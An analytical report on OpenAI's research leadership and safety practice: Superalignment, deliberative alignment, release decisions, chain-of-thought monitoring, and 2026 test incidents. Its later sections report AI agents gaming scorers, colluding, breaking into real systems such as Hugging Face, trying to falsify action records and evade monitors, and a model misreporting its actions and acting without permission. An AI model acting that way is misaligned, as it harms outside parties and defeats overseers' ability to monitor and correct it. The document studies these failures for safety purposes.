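Jerry Tworek, who led o1, left OpenAI because he thought risky fundamental research was no longer possible there. According to The Decoder, he told the podcast Core Memory that measures such as user growth had taken priority. When asked about advertising in ChatGPT, he said that it was a business strategy and that he worked on training models.

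Part of Tworek's complaint is that teams had fixed responsibilities, which made it hard to pursue an idea that crossed their boundaries. OpenAI had about 30 employees when he joined, and any company that grows as much as it has will probably become more rigid, whoever leads its research.

He also blamed competition among AI companies, including OpenAI. They have to keep showing strong results to hold on to users and justify the cost of their chips, so they all improve the same kind of model and sell products that most people cannot tell apart. Researchers who want to work on something else struggle to find a place to do it.

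Pachocki's essay contains the opposing argument, though it was not written as a reply to Tworek. He describes OpenAI's decision to concentrate on a few directions that could use more compute, and he presents new algorithms largely as discoveries made along the way. If good ideas mostly come from working at scale, a company loses little by turning down small, unusual projects. Tworek is betting that some important ideas will not be found that way. OpenAI's history partly supports both views, since reasoning models were a speculative project until the first results and a very scalable one afterward.

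Both men were veterans of OpenAI's early RL projects, so the disagreement also makes it hard to speak of a single culture that came from games.

Enthusiasm for RL also spread to people from other fields. Jason Wei, known for his work on prompting language models, writes in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning* that he became an "RL diehard" within a year. He concludes from RL that people, like models, should start by imitating others and then learn from the results of their own actions. Wei had helped build o1, and working on that successful project apparently convinced him of RL's value.

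### Would other leaders have done the same?

RL's success is enough to explain its growth. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, OpenAI achieved o1's improvement without using much more training compute. The news site Transformer reports in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that reasoning training for a time matched the gains from larger pretraining runs at a tiny fraction of the cost. By April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* had found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Managers from any background would have put more money into a method with that record, particularly when pretraining had stalled.

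The leaders' background better explains the timing. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the pseudonymous LessWrong writer nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's showed a similar change only in late 2025. The writer suspects that large-scale RL gave both companies the same boost, but that Anthropic got it later. This fits the difference between OpenAI's Dota veterans and Anthropic's founders, who came from language models and preference tuning. But the more common explanation for Anthropic's speed-up is that coding agents were helping its researchers, and a smaller supply of chips could also have delayed it.

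Commercial demand explains much of the choice of tasks. Programming is easy to check and customers pay for it, and either reason would be enough for a company to concentrate on it. Tworek singled out Anthropic for its coding models and agents, which had won over many developers even though Anthropic had less compute and a smaller team than OpenAI. Anthropic's leaders didn't need experience with games to see the opportunity in coding.

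It is harder to judge how much Pachocki's background influenced OpenAI's decision to pursue an automated researcher. Coding agents made the project feasible, and every laboratory had a competitive reason to want it. But OpenAI chose it over mathematics, where its models were already winning contests, and Pachocki justified the choice with the same argument about scale that he applies to the company's work since 2017. His background probably affected how early and how fully OpenAI committed to this goal, but it is less likely to have determined the goal itself, because if one laboratory could automate its research, the others would have little choice but to follow.

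## Safety staff in the training and release of reasoning models

In July 2023, at about the time of the first RLSlow results, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the team a fifth of its computing power, but the team lasted only ten months. By late 2026, OpenAI's safety staff could help stop a training run, and their tests had kept a finished model off the market.

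### The Superalignment team

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), they argued that preference tuning would eventually fail because it relies on people, who could not reliably judge the answers of a model much smarter than themselves. They gave themselves four years to solve the main technical problems. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher roughly as good as a human one, then run it on a vast amount of computing power. To check their methods, they would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether the methods detected the misalignment. OpenAI later set a similar goal of building an automated AI researcher, which Pachocki also wants for work on alignment.

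The pledge was for 20% of the compute that OpenAI had "secured to date", spread over four years. That is a fixed amount, so its share of the total would shrink as the company grew. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, the same amount would be 10% after one year and 5% after two. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never made clear to the team how it would count the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year, for example, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of it in the fourth year. About six people familiar with the team's work said that it never received anything close to the promised amount. The team instead got its compute through an ordinary budget that the company reassessed every quarter.

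Leike resigned in May 2024, in the same week OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure. Explaining his resignation, he said that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also said he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities. In posts quoted by Lawfare, he wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute". Lawfare also reported that OpenAI dissolved the team almost as soon as he and Sutskever had left.

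Leike and Fortune's anonymous sources both said that Superalignment was short of compute. The shortage is harder to blame on the veterans of the games projects. Pachocki became chief scientist only that week, and for most of the team's existence the chief scientist was one of its leaders. The work that became o1 needed GPUs that other teams wanted, so it may have competed with Superalignment for them, but Leike's complaint was about products.

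OpenAI had set up Superalignment to research the safety of future systems, in addition to its work on the safety of its current models. Closing Superalignment ended that research program, but other safety staff were still working on the models OpenAI was about to release, including o1. Lawfare's conclusion that OpenAI was no longer taking catastrophic risk seriously therefore goes further than the evidence.

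### Safety staff on o1's credits page

OpenAI lists o1's safety staff in seven groups. The table shows how many of these staff also appear among the project's foundational contributors, research leaders, core contributors or contributors. Red teaming means trying to make a model misbehave, and preparedness evaluations test for dangerous abilities.

| Safety group | People | Also in the research lists |
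|---|---|---|
| Safety leads | 8 | 4: Boaz Barak, Saachi Jain, Tejal Patwardhan, Eric Wallace |
| Safety research | 14 | 4: Keren Gu-Lemberg, Melody Guan, Manas Joglekar, Randall Lin |
| Safety infrastructure | 17 | none |
| Preparedness evaluations | 17 | 3: Kevin Liu, Katy Shi, Michele Wang |
| External red teaming | 3 | none |
| Internal red teaming | 4 | 3: Bowen Baker, Karina Nguyen, Wojciech Zaremba |
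| Safety leadership | 7 | 1: Mia Glaese |

(The page names a "Sam Toizer" among the safety leads and a Sam Toyer in safety research. They are probably the same person.)

Fifteen of the 70 names, including half of the safety leads, appear on both the research and safety lists. Eleven of the 15 were contributors, the lowest of the four research ranks, and three were core contributors. The other was Zaremba, the only one of the seven research leaders on the safety list. The list includes none of the 21 foundational contributors. Zaremba and Baker, who both helped to test o1 for safety, had earlier worked on reinforcement learning for games or robots.

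A credits page can show that safety researchers helped build the model as well as test it, but not what they changed, when they joined, or which of their proposals the project's leaders turned down. Someone who persuaded the leaders to alter the training plan would get the same credit as someone who prepared a set of test questions in the final month. A person listed under both development and safety might also be a model developer who helped with red teaming for a few days.

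OpenAI's alignment team had led the whole InstructGPT project, so it decided what to train for as well as what to test. On o1, safety was a separate part of a project that other people led. The safety staff did develop a method for training o1, which is the best evidence that they influenced its training.

### How deliberative alignment works

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company taught its reasoning models to follow its safety rules. Guan was the first of the paper's 15 authors, all of whom appear on o1's credits page. Twelve were safety staff, including Barak, Jain and Wallace. The other three, Hongyu Ren, Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung, were foundational contributors to o1. None of the eight senior o1 researchers with backgrounds in games, control or formal proof was an author.

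Under preference tuning, people use written guidelines to judge answers, but the model sees only the results of their judgments and has to infer the rules. Constitutional AI, a method associated with Anthropic, has a model do the judging according to written principles. There too, the principles help to produce the training data, but the trained model never learns their text. Deliberative alignment teaches the model the rules themselves and how to reason about them. It has four steps:

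1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gives the model requests that raise safety questions, together with the rules for that kind of request. The model reasons about the rules and writes an answer. A second model, which can also read the rules, acts as a judge and filters out poor examples.
3. OpenAI removes the rules from the requests and trains the model to imitate the remaining examples, including the chains of thought.
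4. It then uses reinforcement learning, with the judge providing a reward for answers that follow the rules.

The third step is what makes the model learn the rules. Let $x$ be a request, $s$ the relevant rules, $c$ a chain of thought and $y$ an answer. The model wrote its examples with both $x$ and $s$ in front of it, but training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(c,y\mid x)\right],$$

in which $s$ no longer appears. To make a chain of thought that refers to the rules more probable, the model has to store something about them in its weights. It can then recall them when a user asks a similar question, without anyone supplying the text.

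In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks how to take payments for a pornographic website without being traced by the police. The user has written the request in a simple letter-substitution code and told the model not to print the decoded message. o1 decodes it in its chain of thought, notes that the user seems to be trying to trick it, considers OpenAI's policy on helping people break the law, and refuses.

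No human has to write example answers or chains of thought, so OpenAI can produce the training data cheaply once it has the rules and the requests. But the method again relies on learned judges, which the model in training might learn to exploit. The third step also directly shapes the chain of thought, which OpenAI otherwise tries not to supervise.

### Refusals and over-refusals

OpenAI measured both how often a model complied with harmful requests and how often it refused harmless ones, because a model that refuses everything is safe but useless. Suppose a cautious model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and 30 of 100 harmless ones. Making it more lenient might lower these figures to 70 and 10, which reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A model that refuses 95 harmful requests and only five harmless ones must be better at telling the two apart.

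OpenAI reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, better than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless requests. It compared well with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same tests. The jailbreak score counted only the most effective tenth of the attacks on each request, so many easy refusals could not offset a few serious failures. o1 scored close to the maximum on several tests, and OpenAI said that the training also carried over to kinds of situations it had not covered.

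These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the method, because o1 could reason and the other models mostly could not. When a request is disguised, working out what it says may matter as much as knowing the rule. Still, the results support OpenAI's claim that reasoning could be made to serve safety. Lightman and colleagues had similarly found that a method they considered safer also gave better results in mathematics.

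The safety staff's influence was limited. The model first learns to reason without any safety data, and learns the safety rules only afterwards. The method therefore changed how a finished reasoning model behaved, but did not require the project's leaders to change how they produced it.

Outside researchers have since adapted the approach. *STAR-1* (2025) wrote rules for eight categories of harm, drawing on the published usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. The team matched these rules to requests and had DeepSeek-R1 reason about the 41,000 combinations. The team needed only about 1,000 of the resulting examples to train other models. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces some of the unsafe behavior that survives this kind of training back to the base model, and uses this finding to make answers safer at test time. The finding is a reason to doubt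 that a late stage of training can fully replace what a model learned earlier.

The method also had a more secure place at OpenAI than the people who usually do such work there. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* credited it to the company's ninth alignment team, joking that the earlier ones had left to found Anthropic, quit in protest or fallen to plane crashes, floods and wild beasts.

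### Recommendations, decisions and pauses

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs before release. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 covers legal requirements such as those in the European Union's AI Act and does not replace the earlier framework.

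The framework has two main thresholds for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The Critical rule gives safety staff a reason to intervene in training, but it had little practical effect until a model came close to that threshold.

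In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had critical cybersecurity abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model at that level. With suitable tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

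Between those dates, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was on hold while staff trained smaller models and looked for more evidence of alignment. The company now required such evidence throughout training and was applying its main alignment techniques at more stages, for example by training models to be honest about what they had done. This began to address the limitation of deliberative alignment in 2024, which had added safety training only after the model could reason.

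Safety staff also gained a role in stopping runs. If monitoring finds that a model has probably crossed an important security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. In September, a person began reviewing one such alert within minutes, but the work continued for another two and a half hours, according to the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞's report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1.

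The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the monitored activity. OpenAI had promised Superalignment the same fraction of a different total, but for the long-term research that Sutskever and Leike had planned. The company also moved safety and alignment work to its new, more secure computing environments before other work, whereas in 2024 Leike's team had complained of having to fight for compute.

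The leaders' background explains little of this. Pachocki had been chief scientist for more than two years when OpenAI introduced these rules, and the company attributed them to Astra's abilities and to a July incident in which its models broke out of a test.

### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest than the previous version about which actions it had taken, and more likely to continue without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that researchers had raised these problems during internal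 testing.

Saachi Jain, by then OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the company's explanation, telling reporters that the model "didn’t quite meet the bar", according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Two years earlier, she had been one of o1's safety leads, had appeared on both its safety and research lists, and had co-written the deliberative alignment paper. Her role shows that safety staff had real influence on the decision, but not that they could have imposed it, since OpenAI's published rules let its leaders make the final decision.

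The faults also differed from those OpenAI had emphasized in its results for o1. Those tests measured whether a model would refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra's problems arose during legitimate work. They may have been connected to its strengths, because training that rewards a model only for finishing tasks does not encourage it to stop and ask.

A check at the end of training can keep a model from the public, but it has several weaknesses. By then the company has paid for the training and announced or scheduled the product. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. The check also does not address the risks of using a model inside the company. In addition, a developer can adjust a rejected model and test it again. If an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing by luck,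 and the developer tests five versions with the same underlying fault, the chance that at least one passes is $1-0.9^5$, or 41%, assuming independent results.

OpenAI said it would keep using the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra for later versions while it worked on the faults, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The decision was therefore more a delay than a permanent rejection. That is reasonable if the later training fixed the faults, but worrying if it only taught the model to do better on the tests.

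Safety staff who influence training can deal with a fault before the company depends on the model. But their work is harder for outsiders to see, and managers can more easily sacrifice it to other priorities, as happened with Superalignment's compute. Refusing to release a model is public and costs the company money, so it is more convincing evidence that the company takes its tests seriously.

### Stricter requirements in November 2026

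OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, combines both kinds of control. It divides a model's life into research, employee use and public release, with a safety review between stages.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment without live internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Use by employees | The internet, internal messages and OpenAI's source code | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
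| Public release | Users' own tasks and systems | Alignment, automatic filters and later investigation |

Employees may use a new model for real work well before customers do, so the review before they get access matters. OpenAI now tests at that stage whether the model tries to get around restrictions and how easily monitors can detect unsafe actions. Some tests replay records of earlier programming sessions to see how the new model would behave in them.

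OpenAI does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm during research. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, even if individual researchers have not built a stop function into their programs. If that system fails, the output of the most capable research models also stops. When monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, the work now pauses automatically, without staff having to agree.

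EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged that requiring stronger evidence slows its releases and that it had held back other models besides GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had gone further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day it shelved Astra. It argued that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any major reinforcement learning run, though it described the full standard as something to work towards.

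Any employee can propose that OpenAI make a safety incident public, and the Safety Advisory Group decides if staff disagree. The group still only advises on whether to release a model. Jackson (2026) objects in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that even a well-run company should not make such decisions alone, because it has a financial interest in having the best model on the market and its competitors may not wait. The objection applies whichever staff run the tests. Jain's team could persuade OpenAI to hold back a model, but it had no say over what Google, Meta or xAI released in the meantime.

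## OpenAI's rule against training on the chain of thought

OpenAI's research leaders themselves decided to reward a reasoning model for its results but not to reward or punish what it wrote in its chain of thought, so that people could read the text for signs of bad intentions. Pachocki calls this monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment training works. He says the company understood the potential importance of this monitoring while it was still developing reasoning models.

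### Why the reward should ignore the reasoning

Suppose a model in training earns one point for writing a program that passes some tests. An honest attempt passes 40% of the time, while cheating always passes. The developer could reward only the result, or could also have a second model read the chain of thought and subtract a point for any mention of cheating.

| What the model does | Average reward for the result alone | Average reward with the penalty |
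|---|---|---|
| Tries honestly | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 1 | 1 |

If training rewards only the result, the model gains nothing by hiding a plan to cheat. If training also penalizes such plans in the chain of thought, honest work earns more reward than open cheating, but cheating without writing down the plan earns the most. Leaving the chain of thought out of the reward makes cheating easier to notice, so the developer can fix the tests, but it does not stop the model from cheating.

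OpenAI published evidence for this argument in March 2025 in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues. The team had GPT-4o monitor a much more capable reasoning model during its training on programming tasks. On two common kinds of cheating, GPT-4o caught 95% of cases when it could read the chain of thought and 60% when it saw only the model's actions and answers. In another experiment, the team made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. A little of this training improved the model, but too much taught it to hide its intentions while it kept cheating.

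Baker and colleagues concluded that developers who don't train a model's reasoning directly may have to accept a slightly weaker or more expensive model. They called this a "monitorability tax".

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had recommended nearly the opposite, arguing that rewarding good reasoning steps would be safer than rewarding outcomes alone. Bowen Baker co-wrote both papers. The 2023 team had not used its grades for reasoning steps to train the model that wrote the solutions, so it could not have seen this problem.

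At least five of the monitoring paper's nine authors had worked on games or robotics. Pachocki and David Farhi had worked on the Dota project, Wojciech Zaremba on robotics and Baker on the hide-and-seek experiments. Joost Huizinga had helped develop Go-Explore, a method for exploring difficult Atari games. Baker, Farhi and Huizinga made up the core research team. By contrast, none of o1's senior researchers with such a background had co-written the deliberative alignment paper.

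Anyone who has trained game-playing programs has probably seen them exploit a badly chosen reward, and this experience may have made the rule seem natural. But Pachocki does not make that connection, and alignment researchers had described the same problem in 2017. Melody Guan, the first author of the deliberative alignment paper, also helped write the monitoring paper. The rule is good evidence that OpenAI's reasoning researchers cared about safety, but weaker evidence that they learned to do so from games.

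### Why o1 hid its reasoning from users

OpenAI did not let users read o1-preview's full chain of thought. Pachocki says the aim was to avoid pressure to supervise it. Baker and colleagues give the example of a model asked for help with a dangerous chemical, which might go through harmful details before deciding to refuse. If users could see those details, the company would have to train the model to leave them out, and that training might also teach it to leave out bad intentions. Showing users a summary written by another model avoids the need for that training.

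In a footnote, Pachocki gives a secondary reason, which was to stop competitors from training their own models on o1's reasoning. DeepSeek later showed that this was a serious commercial concern by successfully training small models on R1's solutions.

OpenAI mentioned both monitoring and "competitive advantage" when it released o1, so Pachocki did not invent the safety motive afterwards. He says safety was always the more important motive, but the decision isn't evidence of that, because both motives favored it.

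The programmer Simon Willison wrote at the time, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, that hiding how a model had dealt with a complex prompt felt like "a big step backwards" for developers who need to understand its behavior.

The secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check OpenAI's safety claims. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its report on the model's safety tests, reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, could read Astra's reasoning for two of its three days of testing. Apollo could not read the reasoning of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 for some comparisons.

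### The joint statement of July 2025

Researchers from competing laboratories publicly supported monitoring four months after OpenAI's paper. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect monitorability. The 41 authors included 11 people from Google DeepMind, six from OpenAI and five from Anthropic. The six from OpenAI included Pachocki, Farhi, Baker and Zaremba. John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever, who both co-wrote the 2023 paper on rewarding steps, endorsed the 2025 paper.

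The paper's main argument is based on the design of the Transformer. For each token, information passes through a fixed number of layers in one direction. To start another long calculation from a late layer's result, the model has to write out intermediate text and read it back. Problems that are hard enough therefore require some of the reasoning to appear in the text. Models also tend to write out their reasoning when they don't need to, but Korbak and colleagues consider that tendency a less reliable basis for monitoring.

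Pretraining on human text gives a model a strong tendency to use words as people do, though the model could in principle use them as a private code. A summary of a later talk by Tomek Korbak, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (2025), describes this tendency as luck.

A company could follow OpenAI's rule and still lose the ability to read its models' reasoning, because direct training on the chain of thought is only one of the four threats in the statement. Reinforcement learning on results alone does not reward a model for staying readable, and could gradually move its reasoning away from ordinary English. Rewarding answers that look good may also affect the reasoning, because the same network writes both. New designs might let a model do long calculations without writing anything.

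The statement therefore recommends measuring how well monitors can understand a model, publishing the results, and using them in decisions about training and release. If the reasoning became harder to monitor during a run, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. The statement says a small loss of monitorability might be worth accepting for a dramatic improvement in alignment, so it does not call for an absolute ban on training the chain of thought.

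### Accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that they accidentally showed the chain of thought to graders, which are language models whose scores help determine the reward. Training could therefore have rewarded a model for reasoning that merely looked good.

At Anthropic, an error exposed the reasoning in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and an earlier, much smaller error had also affected Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4 was also trained against its chain of thought, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid such training.

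Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, estimated that one person could have built a fairly reliable check in a couple of weeks. It added that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on readable reasoning, so keeping the reasoning readable had not been a top priority. It also praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem.

OpenAI then found that it had made the same mistake. A new automated scan of past training runs showed that graders had received the reasoning of several models. The affected grader had scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. OpenAI reported that access to the reasoning had not measurably changed the grader's scores, and that its measure of monitorability had stayed fairly constant.

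Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly accepted this. The reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident had raised about releasing the models, but could not rule out a rare and serious effect. If a model revealed a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked it down each time, that would be only 15 in every million attempts overall. But OpenAI's training runs are so large that even this might teach the model not to mention the subject. The reviewer put the chance that the accident had suppressed anything of this kind at about 3%.

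The same review warned against focusing too much on such accidents, since other parts of training may have larger effects. For example, OpenAI sometimes trains new models to imitate the output of older ones, so a new model could inherit reasoning that is already hard to monitor.

### DeepSeek and Google DeepMind

DeepSeek deliberately shaped R1's chain of thought by rewarding the model for staying in one language and training it on rewritten examples of reasoning. R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese, a mild case of the drift that the joint statement describes. DeepSeek also let users read R1's reasoning. These steps made the reasoning easier to follow, but did not necessarily make it complete or honest.

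Google DeepMind's practice is less clear. Eleven of its researchers signed the joint statement as individuals, so their signatures do not commit the company to a policy or show how it trains Gemini.

### Why monitoring is getting weaker

In September 2026, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing" for three reasons. First, models now communicate with people, other AI systems and software tools while they reason, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to avoid supervising the reasoning itself. Second, models have become better at controlling how they reason. Third, improved pretraining lets them solve more problems without writing anything down.

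OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra found a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. Most of the decrease came from shorter chains of thought, some of them almost empty. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the earlier paper in which Guan, Wang and colleagues developed the tests, found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. When Astra wrote longer chains of thought, it came close to GPT-5.6 Sol's monitorability on most of the tests. Making Astra write more might therefore recover some of the loss, but each answer would cost more.

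Transformer reported that the British government's AI Security Institute found that Astra, without writing any reasoning, could solve mathematics problems that would take a human expert about half an hour. That time was about ten times the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the institute cautioned that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data.

The change in models' control over their reasoning was just as large. OpenAI gave them instructions about how to think, such as to use only lowercase letters. For chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, OpenAI reported these success rates:

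| Model | Followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

As recently as March 2026, OpenAI had described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor. In adversarial tests, Astra sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors, though apparently not on tasks it could do only by reasoning in writing.

Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. That could mean OpenAI had broken its rule, but the company was "fairly confident" that no significant direct grading had taken place. If the company is right, monitorability declined even though OpenAI followed the rule.

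Another suspected cause was Astra's design, which uses a limited form of recurrent depth. In recurrent depth, a model processes the same text several times before it writes the next token. The joint statement had warned about such designs. Pachocki replied that the longest sequence of internal steps in OpenAI's current models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI was also quite confident that design changes did not explain the increase in control.

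OpenAI released Astra because it judged the model better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior. That is encouraging, but if the monitors relied partly on the chain of thought, some of the drop may only mean that they detected less of it. The company promised not to accept further decline "beyond a limit", which it did not specify, unless it found other ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations.

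### Pachocki's call to slow down

Pachocki concludes in the essay that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". He wants developers to slow down voluntarily until they share minimum safety standards, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could then enforce. He also says OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own when necessary.

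Pachocki gives what he considers the strongest opposing argument. Some people will use AI to attack computer systems or develop pathogens, and defenders will need powerful, aligned models to stop them. A developer that slows down alone may leave the best models to less careful competitors. He accepts the need for defense but says it must not become an excuse for recklessness.

Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness at OpenAI, welcomed voluntary slowdowns but objected that it is hard to rely on every developer to slow down when necessary. It is similarly hard to rely on every developer to keep its models monitorable. If a less readable design works better, a company that refuses to use it accepts worse performance, known as the monitorability tax, while its competitors do not.

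Pachocki's own plan also depends on the ability he says is weakening. He wants automated researchers to help solve alignment, but people would have to check whether those systems were doing the work honestly. A model that deliberately did poor safety research could look much like one that had tried and failed, and OpenAI acknowledges that people often cannot tell the two apart from actions alone. Pachocki hopes to combine the chain of thought with monitors that read a network's internal activity, but the monitors are still under development.

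OpenAI has since backed up part of the essay by suspending work in September and shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. But a promise to slow down "as needed" leaves the company to decide when a slowdown is needed.

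## Whether laboratories with different origins have different safety records

If leaders' backgrounds affect how safe a laboratory's models are, laboratories with different origins should have different safety records. Veterans of games projects run research at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and helped found xAI, while Anthropic, DeepSeek and Meta have drawn more on language-model researchers. The laboratories with games veterans should then have consistently worse records, perhaps because their leaders are used to pushing hard for a score, or consistently better ones, if experience with games makes researchers warier of bad rewards.

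In the summer of 2026, four of the six companies confirmed that their models had broken into real computer systems during tests.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest case began in July, when OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with a benchmark called ExploitGym. Some of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI and published a reconstruction of the events, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

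Each agent had to attack a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be attacked that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some agents with impossible tasks found a way to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

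OpenAI at first said that the models were trying to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the secret strings, but expected the scorer to check the record of their actions and reject any string obtained improperly. OpenAI had not set up that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

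The agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined in because they thought it would help the group, and some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the others. They also looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions, and ran small tests of this in about 7% of the transcripts. But they showed little interest in disguising their chains of thought. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may have learned that scorers ignore this text because OpenAI doesn't train on it. If so, that practice helped the investigators, who relied on the chains of thought to work out the agents' motives.

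OpenAI's own investigation found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The company had known since late May that models in testing were reaching the open internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on June 27, but on-call staff let the test continue. Outside investigators could not examine the training or the earlier warnings because OpenAI had limited them to seven questions about the agents' behavior and the benchmark.

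### Claude's break-ins

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30, after searching 141,006 test runs, and added a fourth in September. In each one, Claude was instructed to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional network and told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left it connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

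Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had kept writing that it was in a simulation. In its September assessment, Anthropic said it should not have relied so heavily on the model's stated beliefs. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 partway through the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model became more willing to mention possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

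Anthropic found no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide evidence. This sounds much better than OpenAI's case, but each Claude model was working alone and had no other agents to contact. Anthropic therefore simulated a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack that included a message board. None of the eight production models it tested carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to exploit flawed rewards did so in 38% of runs. This suggests that training made the difference, although the production models may have behaved better because they suspected a test.

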